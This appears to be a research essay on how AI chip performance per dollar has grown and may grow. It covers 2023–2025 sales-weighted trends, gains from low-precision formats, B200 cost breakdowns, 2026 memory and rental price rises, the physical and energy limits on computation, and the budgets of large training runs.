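The TPU v6e offered two and a half times as much as the average, but it took less than 3% of the money.

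Over the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025, average performance per dollar rose from 5.6e11 to 1.4e12 bit-operations per second, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only about 6% a year. The price of an H100 fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, but H100s were also displacing chips that offered better value. Chips other than the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, fell from 31% of spending in the first quarter of 2023 to 13% in the fourth. Growth sped up when Blackwell arrived. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than a dollar spent in 2024, compared with a 23% gain from 2023 to 2024. By the end of 2025 most buyers had switched to Blackwell, and average performance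 per dollar rose by only 2% or 3% in the final quarter.

An exponential curve fits this pattern badly. The average rose by a factor of 2.5 over the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, which is 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the average stayed flat and then jumped, which makes the fitted line steeper. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the next generation of chips brings a smaller or larger jump.

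A longer comparison gives some support to the 49%. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, and offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also an increase of 49% a year over nine years, though the comparison uses only two chips.

### Why the series disagree

| Series | Sample | Measure of speed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
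|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1940–2001 | Standard operations | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Computers, 1940–2014 | Instructions | 56% | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, up to 2008 | Floating-point test program | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Peak 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | Peak 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
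| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, up to 2025 | Peak 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, up to 2025 | Peak 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Purchases of 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Peak bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years |

Inflation explains a little of the spread. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look slower because part of the rise in chip prices is general inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's 2026 series would show 45% instead of 49%.

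The choice of price affects the level of FLOP per dollar more than its growth rate. A series built on launch prices misses later cuts, such as the H100's fall from $30,000 to $26,000. Epoch AI's 2026 series includes that cut but keeps a single price for every other chip. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, which is far below what an outside customer would pay for comparable hardware. This pricing has little effect on the average because these chips account for a small share of spending. The three Nvidia rows for the end of 2025 average 2.1, compared with 2.3 for the whole market.

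Weighting chips by sales can make the measured trend in FLOP per dollar faster or slower. In 2023, buyers moved to H100s even though other chips offered more peak speed per dollar, which slowed the rise in the average. In 2025, they moved from H100s to Blackwell, and the average rose faster than the FLOP per dollar of any individual chip. These shifts should roughly cancel out over many generations, but three years is too short for that.

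How each series treats number formats has the largest effect on its estimate of growth in FLOP per dollar. An earlier AI Impacts study of GPUs, which Epoch AI cites, found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in 16-bit with combined multiply-and-add steps. The fastest rate is based on only nine data points, but this ordering is what one would expect as manufacturers devote more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic.

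### Gains from narrower number formats

Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed. This helps anyone who can train with the shorter numbers, but it can be done only a few times. A forecast for 2050 or 2100 therefore needs to separate this gain from improvements that might continue.

The two series from Del Sozzo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much long-run growth came from lower precision. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no built-in 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. It therefore includes the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which the 32-bit series leaves out. The 16-bit series grows by 40.8% a year and the 32-bit series by 31.3%, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 3.5 over 18 years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the growth in the 16-bit series.

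A fifth is probably too low, because the 32-bit series also includes some gains from lower-precision formats. From 2020 on, it counts a format called TF32, which keeps the range of a 32-bit number but only about the precision of a 16-bit one. An H100 is about seven times faster in TF32 than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Some of that speedup comes from circuits designed for matrix multiplication and some from the shorter numbers, but the published data don't separate the two.

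Shorter number formats should not inflate Epoch AI's 2026 series, since a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers gets the same score as before. The GB300 is an exception. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, its standalone version, the B300, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit, so halving the length of the numbers roughly triples the speed. This raises its score by a factor of about 1.5. In 16-bit arithmetic the GB300 is no faster than the GB200, although it costs about 15% more.

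Removing that factor of 1.5 from every GB300 sold changes the results considerably:

| Epoch AI's 2026 series | As published | Without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the end of 2025 (H100 = 1) | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Fitted growth per year | 49% | 40% |
| Growth per year from first to last quarter | 40% | 30% |

On this calculation, about 25% of the growth between the first and last quarters, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from one chip's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. The remaining growth is 30% to 40% a year, close to Cotra's 32%.

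Claims of much faster progress usually include gains from switching to lower-precision number formats. A GB300 working in 4-bit arithmetic performs about nine times as many operations per dollar as an H100 working in 16-bit. Of that gain, a factor of six comes from the format and 1.5 from the chip. Jensen Huang has said that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years, a rule known as Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the usual evidence for it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which gives nearly double the rate of progress they find.

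Going from 16 bits to 1 bit takes only four halvings. If each one doubled the speed, together they would multiply FLOP per dollar by 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Developers who train in 8-bit already have the gain from the first halving. The later ones also help less than that doubling suggests, because very short numbers introduce rounding errors that can slow training or make it fail. Cotra's path requires an increase of 6.4 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2078, so most of it would have to come from elsewhere.

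### What goes into the price of a chip

A chip's price can fall because it becomes cheaper to make or because the seller accepts less profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* takes apart the B200, the standalone version of the GPU in the GB200. Epoch AI also gives the inputs behind the estimate, and these allow an approximate reconstruction:

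| Part | How the cost arises | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, which do the arithmetic | A $17,000 silicon wafer holds about 65 dies, of which about 60% work; each B200 needs two | $900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | Joins the dies and the memory into one unit | $1,100 |
| Failed packages | If about one in five fails, its dies and memory are lost | $900 |
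| Circuit board, power supply and testing | The remainder | $600 |
| **Total** | | **$6,400** |

The logic dies, which perform the FLOP, account for less than 15% of a B200's production cost. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips beside the logic dies, costs about three times as much. Faster transistors alone would therefore do little to lower the cost of making a B200, though they would let each B200 do more computation.

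Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) puts the four companies' spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $12 billion in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. Newer chips carry much more HBM, with 288 gigabytes per GPU in the GB300 compared with 80 in the H100.

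Nvidia sells a B200 for far more than the $6,400 it costs to produce. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80%, meaning that production costs take up about 20% of the selling price, which implies a price of about $32,000. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gave a price range of $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. The margin is probably somewhat lower than 80%, because Nvidia sells most of these GPUs inside larger systems with lower margins. Nvidia also pays for research, chip design and software out of this margin, so only part of it is profit.

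Spending across the whole industry is also in line with Nvidia's margin, given that Google and Amazon buy chips at lower margins. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the four companies' chips used $52 billion of components in 2025, about a quarter of the $196 billion that buyers worldwide spent on AI chips that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips.

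### What Google pays and what Nvidia charges

A large buyer can save money by designing its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the v7, the newest TPU in its data, costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce and that Google pays about $12,000 for it ($9,800 to $14,700). Nvidia's GB200 costs a buyer $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU.

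The two chips have similar peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, about 4.6e15 operations per second for a TPU v7 and about 5e15 for a Blackwell GPU, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Google therefore gets nearly three times as much peak speed per dollar as a company that buys from Nvidia. This estimate depends on the TPU's price, which Google doesn't publish. If the price is $8,000, as one research firm estimates, Google gets more than four times as much.

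A buyer who could get B200s at production cost, by owning the designer or by forcing down its prices, would pay $6,400 instead of $32,000. That would multiply speed per dollar by five. It wouldn't multiply the FLOP per dollar of a training run by five, because a cluster also needs servers, networks, buildings and power. There are three ways to estimate the overall gain:

- The H100 calculation allows $26,000 for the chip and another $26,000 for everything else. Cutting the chip's price by 80% lowers the total from $52,000 to $31,200, so each dollar buys 1.7 times as much.
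- Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, finds that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Even if Nvidia's 80% margin applied to the whole server, removing it would cut the total cost by 48%, a gain of 1.9 times.
- Google claims that the total cost of owning a TPU v7 is about 44% lower than that of a GB200 server, according to Tom's Hardware. If the comparison is per chip, that is a gain of about 1.6 times after allowing for the TPU's slightly lower speed. Google has an interest in a large number, but this one is in line with the other two.

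Removing the designer's margin would therefore raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of somewhat less than two. This would be a one-time gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at 40% growth a year. The production cost of $6,400 still includes the margins of TSMC and the memory makers, so a government that controlled the whole supply chain could raise FLOP per dollar a little more.

### Signs of scarcity in 2026

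Epoch AI's sales-weighted series ends in December 2025. Since then, the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component, has started to rise. In July, Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that memory industry sources thought HBM prices could more than double in 2027. In September, the research firm TrendForce forecast a 121% rise in the average price, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Part of the forecast rise reflects a shift to newer and more expensive types of memory, but *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report of a similar increase for a single product. The price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the newest generation, would rise from $600 to $1,300, or from about $17 to $36 per gigabyte.

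If memory cost 2.2 times as much, a B200 would cost about $4,400 more to make, including the memory lost in failed packages. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by 14%. If it kept its margin at 80%, the price would rise by almost 70%, to about $54,000, and speed per dollar would fall by 40%, undoing more than a year of normal progress. According to 박, chip designers are considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, which would lower the cost of each GPU and let the same memory supply more GPUs, though the shorter stacks would cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte.

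Rental prices have already risen sharply. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported that the price of a B200 had risen from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour and that an order of a thousand GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive. By September the B200 cost $6.75 an hour, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The H100, then four years old, had gone from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month, although old chips normally lose value as better ones appear. Companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips were apparently renting H100s instead.

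The table converts some of these rents into FLOP per dollar, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation in every row. The first row is the price Cotra started from. The October figure is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figure is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | Chip | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar |
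|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | $1.00 | 1.8e17 |
| 2026, before the June increase | B200 | $2.63 | 1.2e18 |
| June 2026 | B200 | $5.10 | 6.4e17 |
| September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | 4.8e17 |
| October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | 5.3e17 |
| November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | 3.4e17 |

Before the increase, a renter got almost seven times as many FLOP per dollar as in 2020. That is growth of about 38% a year, which is consistent with the purchase records. At the November rent, a renter gets less than twice as many as in 2020. These figures come from different markets and aren't strictly comparable. In October, for example, the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53, while customers paid $2.74. Large developers also sign long contracts at lower rates. But differences of that size are too small to explain why the B200 rent more than tripled within a year.

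The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. The EconoTimes figures for the same period are mixed, with rents up 4.7% in a week for the B200 and down 5.7% for the B300. High rents are weak evidence about the long-run trend, since they reflect this year's demand rather than the cost of making the chips. They matter more for a bound on the next two or three years. The figure of 1e18 FLOP per dollar assumes the buyer can get hardware at 2025 prices. Someone who had to rent in late 2026 would have got a third to a half as many FLOP per dollar.

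## How cheap computation could become: physical limits and energy

A bound for 2100 needs a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, because it can't simply extend past growth in chip price-performance. Cotra's ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar was a rough judgement.

The price of electricity provides a check on that number. Every operation uses energy, so even if chips were free, a dollar would buy only as many operations as a dollar's worth of electricity could power.

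### The price of a FLOP when chips are free

The electricity-based ceiling is a product of two numbers:

**FLOP per dollar of electricity = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar**

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the usual unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. At a low price of $0.05 per kWh, a dollar buys 20 kWh, or 7.2e7 joules. An H100 performs 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 700 watts, so it gets about 1.4e12 FLOP from each joule. A dollar of electricity therefore buys about 1e20 FLOP.

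A dollar of electricity buys about 1e20 FLOP. That is about 100 times the 1e18 FLOP that a dollar buys when the owner also has to pay for the hardware, so electricity is still a minor cost. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at $0.10 per kWh, roughly what American industry paid in 2023. The chip sold for $30,000 at the time.

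The figure of 1e20 is also generous, because it assumes the chip always runs at its peak and nothing else in the building uses power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre at full load draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, the network, cooling and electrical losses. With that overhead and a utilisation of 40%, a dollar of electricity buys about 1.7e19 FLOP. An upper bound should leave out these losses, since better engineering could remove much of the loss.

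To reach Cotra's 1e24 FLOP per dollar at the same electricity price, computers would need to perform 1.4e16 FLOP per joule, ten thousand times as many as the H100. At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), that gain would take 27 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, computers would reach this efficiency in about 2050, long before Cotra's path reaches its ceiling in 2078. Electricity costs would therefore not prevent computation from following Cotra's path if efficiency kept improving at this rate.

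The latest generation of chips doesn't fit the trend well. Sharma (2026) points out in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that power per GPU rose from about 1 kilowatt for Nvidia's B200 to between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts for its successor, Rubin. Peak 16-bit speed rose from 2.2e15 to 4e15 FLOP/s, so a Rubin GPU performs no more 16-bit operations per joule than a B200. The gains came in shorter number formats. Nvidia lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1.6e20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.4e21 in 4-bit, or 1.6e12 and 1.4e13 FLOP per joule.

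### Where a chip loses energy

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, which builds logic circuits from pairs of silicon transistors acting as switches. Each time a transistor switches, the circuit charges or discharges a tiny store of electricity, and present designs turn almost all of that energy into heat. Charging the wires between transistors now probably uses more energy than the transistors do.

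Ho and colleagues list typical energy use: a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. An H100 at its peak uses only 0.7 picojoules per operation in total, less than it takes to fetch one bit. This is possible only because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it.

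To find out how far CMOS can improve, Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest energy that each kind of loss could reach:

1. **Switching.** A switch might need as little as 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules. A bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each cycle. With control circuits and other overhead, the range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The middle of these ranges gives 1.9e16 FLOP per joule.
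2. **Wires.** The energy is the capacitance per metre (how much charge the wire takes up at a given voltage) times the wire's length, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, and the voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. The middle of the ranges gives about 1.8e16 FLOP per joule, nearly the same as for switching.
3. **Leakage.** Some current flows even through transistors that are switched off. In the best modern designs this is small enough to ignore.

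They then drew random values from the ranges many times and added the first two losses. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so roughly two thirds of the results should lie between 9e14 and 2.4e16. The mean is well below the midpoints for switching and wires because, in most draws, one of the two losses is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

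Arithmetic on longer numbers takes more energy. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers digit by digit takes 16 times as many steps as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so the estimate for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

At $0.05 per kWh, these limits allow 3.4e23 FLOP per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic and 2.1e22 in 16-bit. Cotra's ceiling of 1e24 is about three times the first figure and almost fifty times the second. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a one in four chance that CMOS could reach that ceiling in 4-bit, and less than a 1% chance that it could in 16-bit. The ceiling's plausibility for CMOS therefore depends heavily on whether developers can train their largest models with 4-bit numbers.

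These odds depend on the ranges behind them, which are largely judgement. The number of switches per operation matters most, because it spans a factor of 100 and affects both the transistors and the wires. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would, and it is hard to know how much of that overhead a general-purpose chip could eliminate.

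### A forecast based on the size of transistors

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) also examines the end of CMOS progress, but its model forecasts a GPU's speed instead of its energy use. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) and the size of the transistors together explain 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale.

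The forecast extends the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. Transistors can't shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, which is close to the size of a silicon atom, and the limit might be as high as 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores become too simple to work well. In the median forecast, transistor size reaches its limit in 2030 and the number of cores in 2033, after which progress stops at between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

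Four years later, the leading chips are at the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's hardware data list 6.7e13 FLOP/s for the H100 and 1.6e14 for AMD's 2023 MI300X. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 1.3e14. That is about twice the H100's speed after four years, whereas the model's trend for top GPUs implies nearly three times. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin has two compute dies in one package and the H100 has one, so speed per die has hardly changed.

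This isn't evidence that transistors have reached their limit early, because Nvidia has devoted more of each chip to circuits that multiply matrices in short number formats, and the model leaves those circuits out. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 30 times as fast in 16-bit as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A plateau in 32-bit speed would therefore be weak evidence of when AI training will stop getting faster. The forecast also leaves out chips stacked in layers and assumes that GPUs stay about the same size.

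The paper converts its limit into 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, but these figures appear to be for a whole GPU, so they probably don't support a ceiling near Cotra's. A GPU that runs at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s for three years performs 1e22 to 1e23 operations in total. At the H100's price of $26,000, that is about 4e17 to 4e18 FLOP per dollar.

### Landauer's limit

Other technologies could replace CMOS, but most of them would still face a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Any computer that erases a bit of information must release at least this much heat:

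**E = kT ln 2**

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is 2.87e-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5e20 bits.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, or disorder, cannot fall. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 before erasure is always 0 afterwards, so erasure halves the number of possible states of the memory and lowers its entropy. To compensate, the memory must release heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings.

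Converting this to FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3e19 FLOP per joule. At $0.05 per kWh, that is 2.2e27 FLOP per dollar, about 2,000 times Cotra's ceiling.

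A working computer would have trouble getting that close. The random motion of atoms can flip a bit held in place by so little energy, and Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. Their most optimistic values for switching alone give 1.1e18 FLOP per joule, or 8e25 FLOP per dollar. Speed is another obstacle. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) notes that Landauer's minimum applies to idealised, very slow operation, and that today's logic gates typically release about 100,000 times as much heat.

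Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings doesn't reduce the total energy needed, even though the minimum for an erasure is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvins, an erasure needs only a hundredth as much energy as at 300. But a refrigerator then has to move the heat from the chip to surroundings at 300 kelvins, and even a perfect one uses 99 joules of work for every joule it removes, which cancels the saving.

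### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the three other input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it erases nothing. A computer built from such gates could carry out a calculation, copy the answer, and then run the steps backwards to clear its memory. It would eventually have to erase only the copied answer.

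The hardware would also have to avoid the ordinary losses of CMOS. Adiabatic circuits do this by raising the voltage on a wire gradually and later recovering most of the stored energy. Taking ten times as long to change the voltage cuts the loss to roughly a tenth. But the owner then needs ten times as many chips to finish the same run in the same time, plus extra memory for the information the computer keeps.

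Running chips more slowly therefore saves money only if chips are cheap compared with electricity, as the electricity-based ceiling assumes. If chips were free, an owner of reversible computers could keep adding chips and slowing them down, and the energy used per FLOP would have no clear lower limit. In practice, the price of chips would limit how far this could go.

Nobody has usefully quantified how far reversible computing could go beyond Landauer's limit. Forethought says only that it could, and Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimate because chip makers would have to redesign their circuits substantially. A bound meant to hold under any technology has to allow for reversible computing, but no existing product gives reason to expect it to matter for AI training in the next few decades.

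### The limits compared with Cotra's ceiling

Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve by about two more orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if it approaches Landauer's limit. The first number comes from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate. The H100 performs 1e20 FLOP per dollar of electricity, so an improvement of two orders of magnitude would give 1e22 and six would give 1e26. Forethought starts from a more efficient 1e13 FLOP per joule, which raises these figures to about 7e22 and 7e26. With either starting point, Cotra's ceiling is above what the current paradigm allows and below Landauer's limit.

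The next table compares the efficiencies. Its last two columns give the energy needed for a run of 2e36 FLOP, Cotra's approximate bound for 2100. An exajoule (EJ) is 1e18 joules, and the world's total energy supply in 2025 was 600 EJ, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | FLOP per dollar at $0.05 per kWh | Energy for 2e36 FLOP | Time for the world to supply it |
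|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4e12 | 1e20 | 1,400,000 EJ | 2,400 years |
| Rubin site, 4-bit | 1.4e13 | 1e21 | 140,000 EJ | 240 years |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 2.1e22 | 6,900 EJ | 11 years |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7e15 | 3.4e23 | 430 EJ | 9 months |
| Needed for Cotra's ceiling | 1.4e16 | 1e24 | 140 EJ | 3 months |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit | 3e19 | 2.2e27 | 0.07 EJ | 1 hour |

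FLOP per dollar on Cotra's path doesn't pass the 16-bit CMOS limit until about 2064, or the 4-bit limit until about 2074, four years before it reaches Cotra's own ceiling. If FLOP per dollar stopped at those limits, the bound for 2100 would fall from 2.4e36 FLOP to 5e34 (16-bit) or 8e35 (4-bit).

Landauer's limit constrains calculations that set no ceiling on FLOP per dollar. In the most optimistic future in *Simplified bio-anchors*, the current trend lasts all century and a dollar buys 3e27 FLOP in 2100. Even if the whole dollar were spent on electricity at $0.05 per kWh, that would require 4.2e19 FLOP per joule, slightly more than Forethought's estimate of the maximum for irreversible computers.

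### Energy as a separate limit

Electricity generation could limit a training run even if the buyer has enough money. At $0.05 per kWh, Cotra's budget of $2.4 trillion for 2100 buys about 170 EJ, whatever the efficiency of the computers. That is 29% of the world's 2025 energy supply of 600 EJ. This percentage understates the demand on electricity generation, because the 600 EJ includes fuel for vehicles and heating, and two thirds of the total is lost as heat, as the think tank Ember notes in the Energy Institute's review.

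The run's time limit makes this energy harder to supply. Using 170 EJ in 100 days takes 20 terawatts, slightly more than the world's current average rate of energy use. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, which is almost 700 times less.

Energy supply will have grown by 2100, though perhaps more slowly than Cotra's budget. It grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2025, according to the Energy Institute, while Cotra assumes that US GDP will grow by 3% a year. At 1.4% a year, the world would supply about 1,700 EJ in 2100, and the run would need a tenth of that. No single buyer could take that much without driving up the price, so $0.05 per kWh is probably too low for a run of this size.

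An energy bound, like a spending bound, can rest on a judgement about the most that one run could use. Suppose this is 1% of the world's energy for a year. Sharma estimates that all data centres used about 0.24% in 2024, so a run using 1% would be a very large project. In 2100, 1% would be 17 EJ, enough for 8e34 FLOP at the 4-bit CMOS limit or 5e33 at the 16-bit limit. Both are well below Cotra's 2.4e36, so for conventional chips, energy could be a tighter limit than money by the end of the century.

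Present-day training runs are far below the limit set by the world's energy use. Sharma multiplies the world's total energy use by 1e12 FLOP per joule, an efficiency that roughly allows for real operating conditions, and gets 2e25 FLOP/s. A year at that speed would come to about 6e32 FLOP, more than 600,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

### Cheaper power and new hardware

Electricity might become much cheaper than $0.05 per kWh, for instance if the cost of solar panels keeps falling. How cheap it would have to be depends on the computers. To get 1e24 FLOP from a dollar of electricity, a buyer would need to pay:

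- about $0.000005 per kWh with H100s;
- about $0.001 per kWh at the 16-bit CMOS limit;
- about $0.017 per kWh at the 4-bit CMOS limit.

Only the last of these looks plausible, and it would require the price to fall by two-thirds. Cheaper electricity would lift the limit set by money but not the limit set by energy, because a run would still need the same number of joules. At the 4-bit limit, 2.4e36 FLOP takes about 510 EJ, or 85% of the world's energy supply in 2025.

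Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold, and that panels in space could add another factor of a billion. With 3,000 times today's supply, a run of 2e36 FLOP at the 16-bit CMOS limit would need 0.4% of a year's energy. But if supply keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.4% a year, reaching that level will take nearly 600 years. The energy limit for 2100 would disappear only if the economy grew much faster than it ever has.

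New hardware is the more promising way past the CMOS limits, because it lowers both the cost and the energy use of a run. Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't cover analogue circuits, optical connections or chips that calculate inside their memory, and Landauer's limit leaves plenty of room for all of them. To reach Cotra's 1e24 FLOP per dollar with electricity at $0.05 per kWh, new hardware would need to be only three times as efficient as the central 4-bit estimate, or about fifty times as efficient as the 16-bit one. Cotra's run would still use 170 EJ at that efficiency. A further tenfold gain would bring it down to 17 EJ, or 1% of world energy supply in 2100, which is the most the energy bound allows.

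Cotra's ceiling is therefore physically possible, but it isn't a natural limit, and conventional chips probably can't reach it. A bound that assumes CMOS and cheap power should use 2e22 to 3e23 FLOP per dollar. A bound that allows any irreversible computer would have to go up to about 2e27 FLOP per dollar, and would then need a separate limit on chip cost.

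## How much money could go into one run

The bound also depends on the budget. Cotra capped it at 1% of US GDP, which is about $300 billion today. The most expensive training runs so far have probably cost less than $1 billion. Whether anyone would pay 300 times as much depends on how much countries and investors have been willing to put into one project, and on how much a better model would earn.

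### Large mobilisations of the past

| Mobilisation | Share of the country's GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about 0.4% |
| NASA during the Apollo programme | about 0.8% |
| British railway building, 1847 | roughly 7% |
| US military spending, 1944 | close to 40% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the closest precedents, since each had one main goal and one government paying for it. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories that made uranium and plutonium, much as most of the cost of a large run goes to hardware. But these shares cover whole projects, and NASA's budget paid for a long series of rockets and spacecraft, so any one flight took a small part of the 0.8%.

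Investment in railways reached 7% of GDP, which shows that private investors will put far more than 1% into a new technology when they expect a profit. But many companies shared that money, and each line could carry paying passengers as soon as it opened. The 7% figure is therefore a better guide to how much the whole AI industry could raise than to how much one run could cost.

Wartime budgets show how much a government can spend when it thinks the country's survival is at stake. Even then, any single project received only a small share. At its peak, the Manhattan Project accounted for about 1% of US war spending.

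### The cost of the largest runs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated costs for 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. They added the value the chips lost during the run, assuming a loss of about 28% a year, to the cost of networking and electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. They estimated that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

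Estimating costs from cloud rental prices gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but the costs were about twice as high. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices the researchers had to estimate, made more difference, raising growth to about 3 times a year. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 outright would have cost $800 million, 20 times the amortised figure.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, but the record cost of a single run has risen more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. It got the same figure from the rental price of 246 million H100-hours and from the chips' loss in value plus the cost of electricity. Grok 4 cost 12 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record grew 2.9 times a year. Poleg's dashboard *The price of the frontier*, which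 uses Epoch AI's data, still put the record at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in July 2026, after adjusting for inflation.

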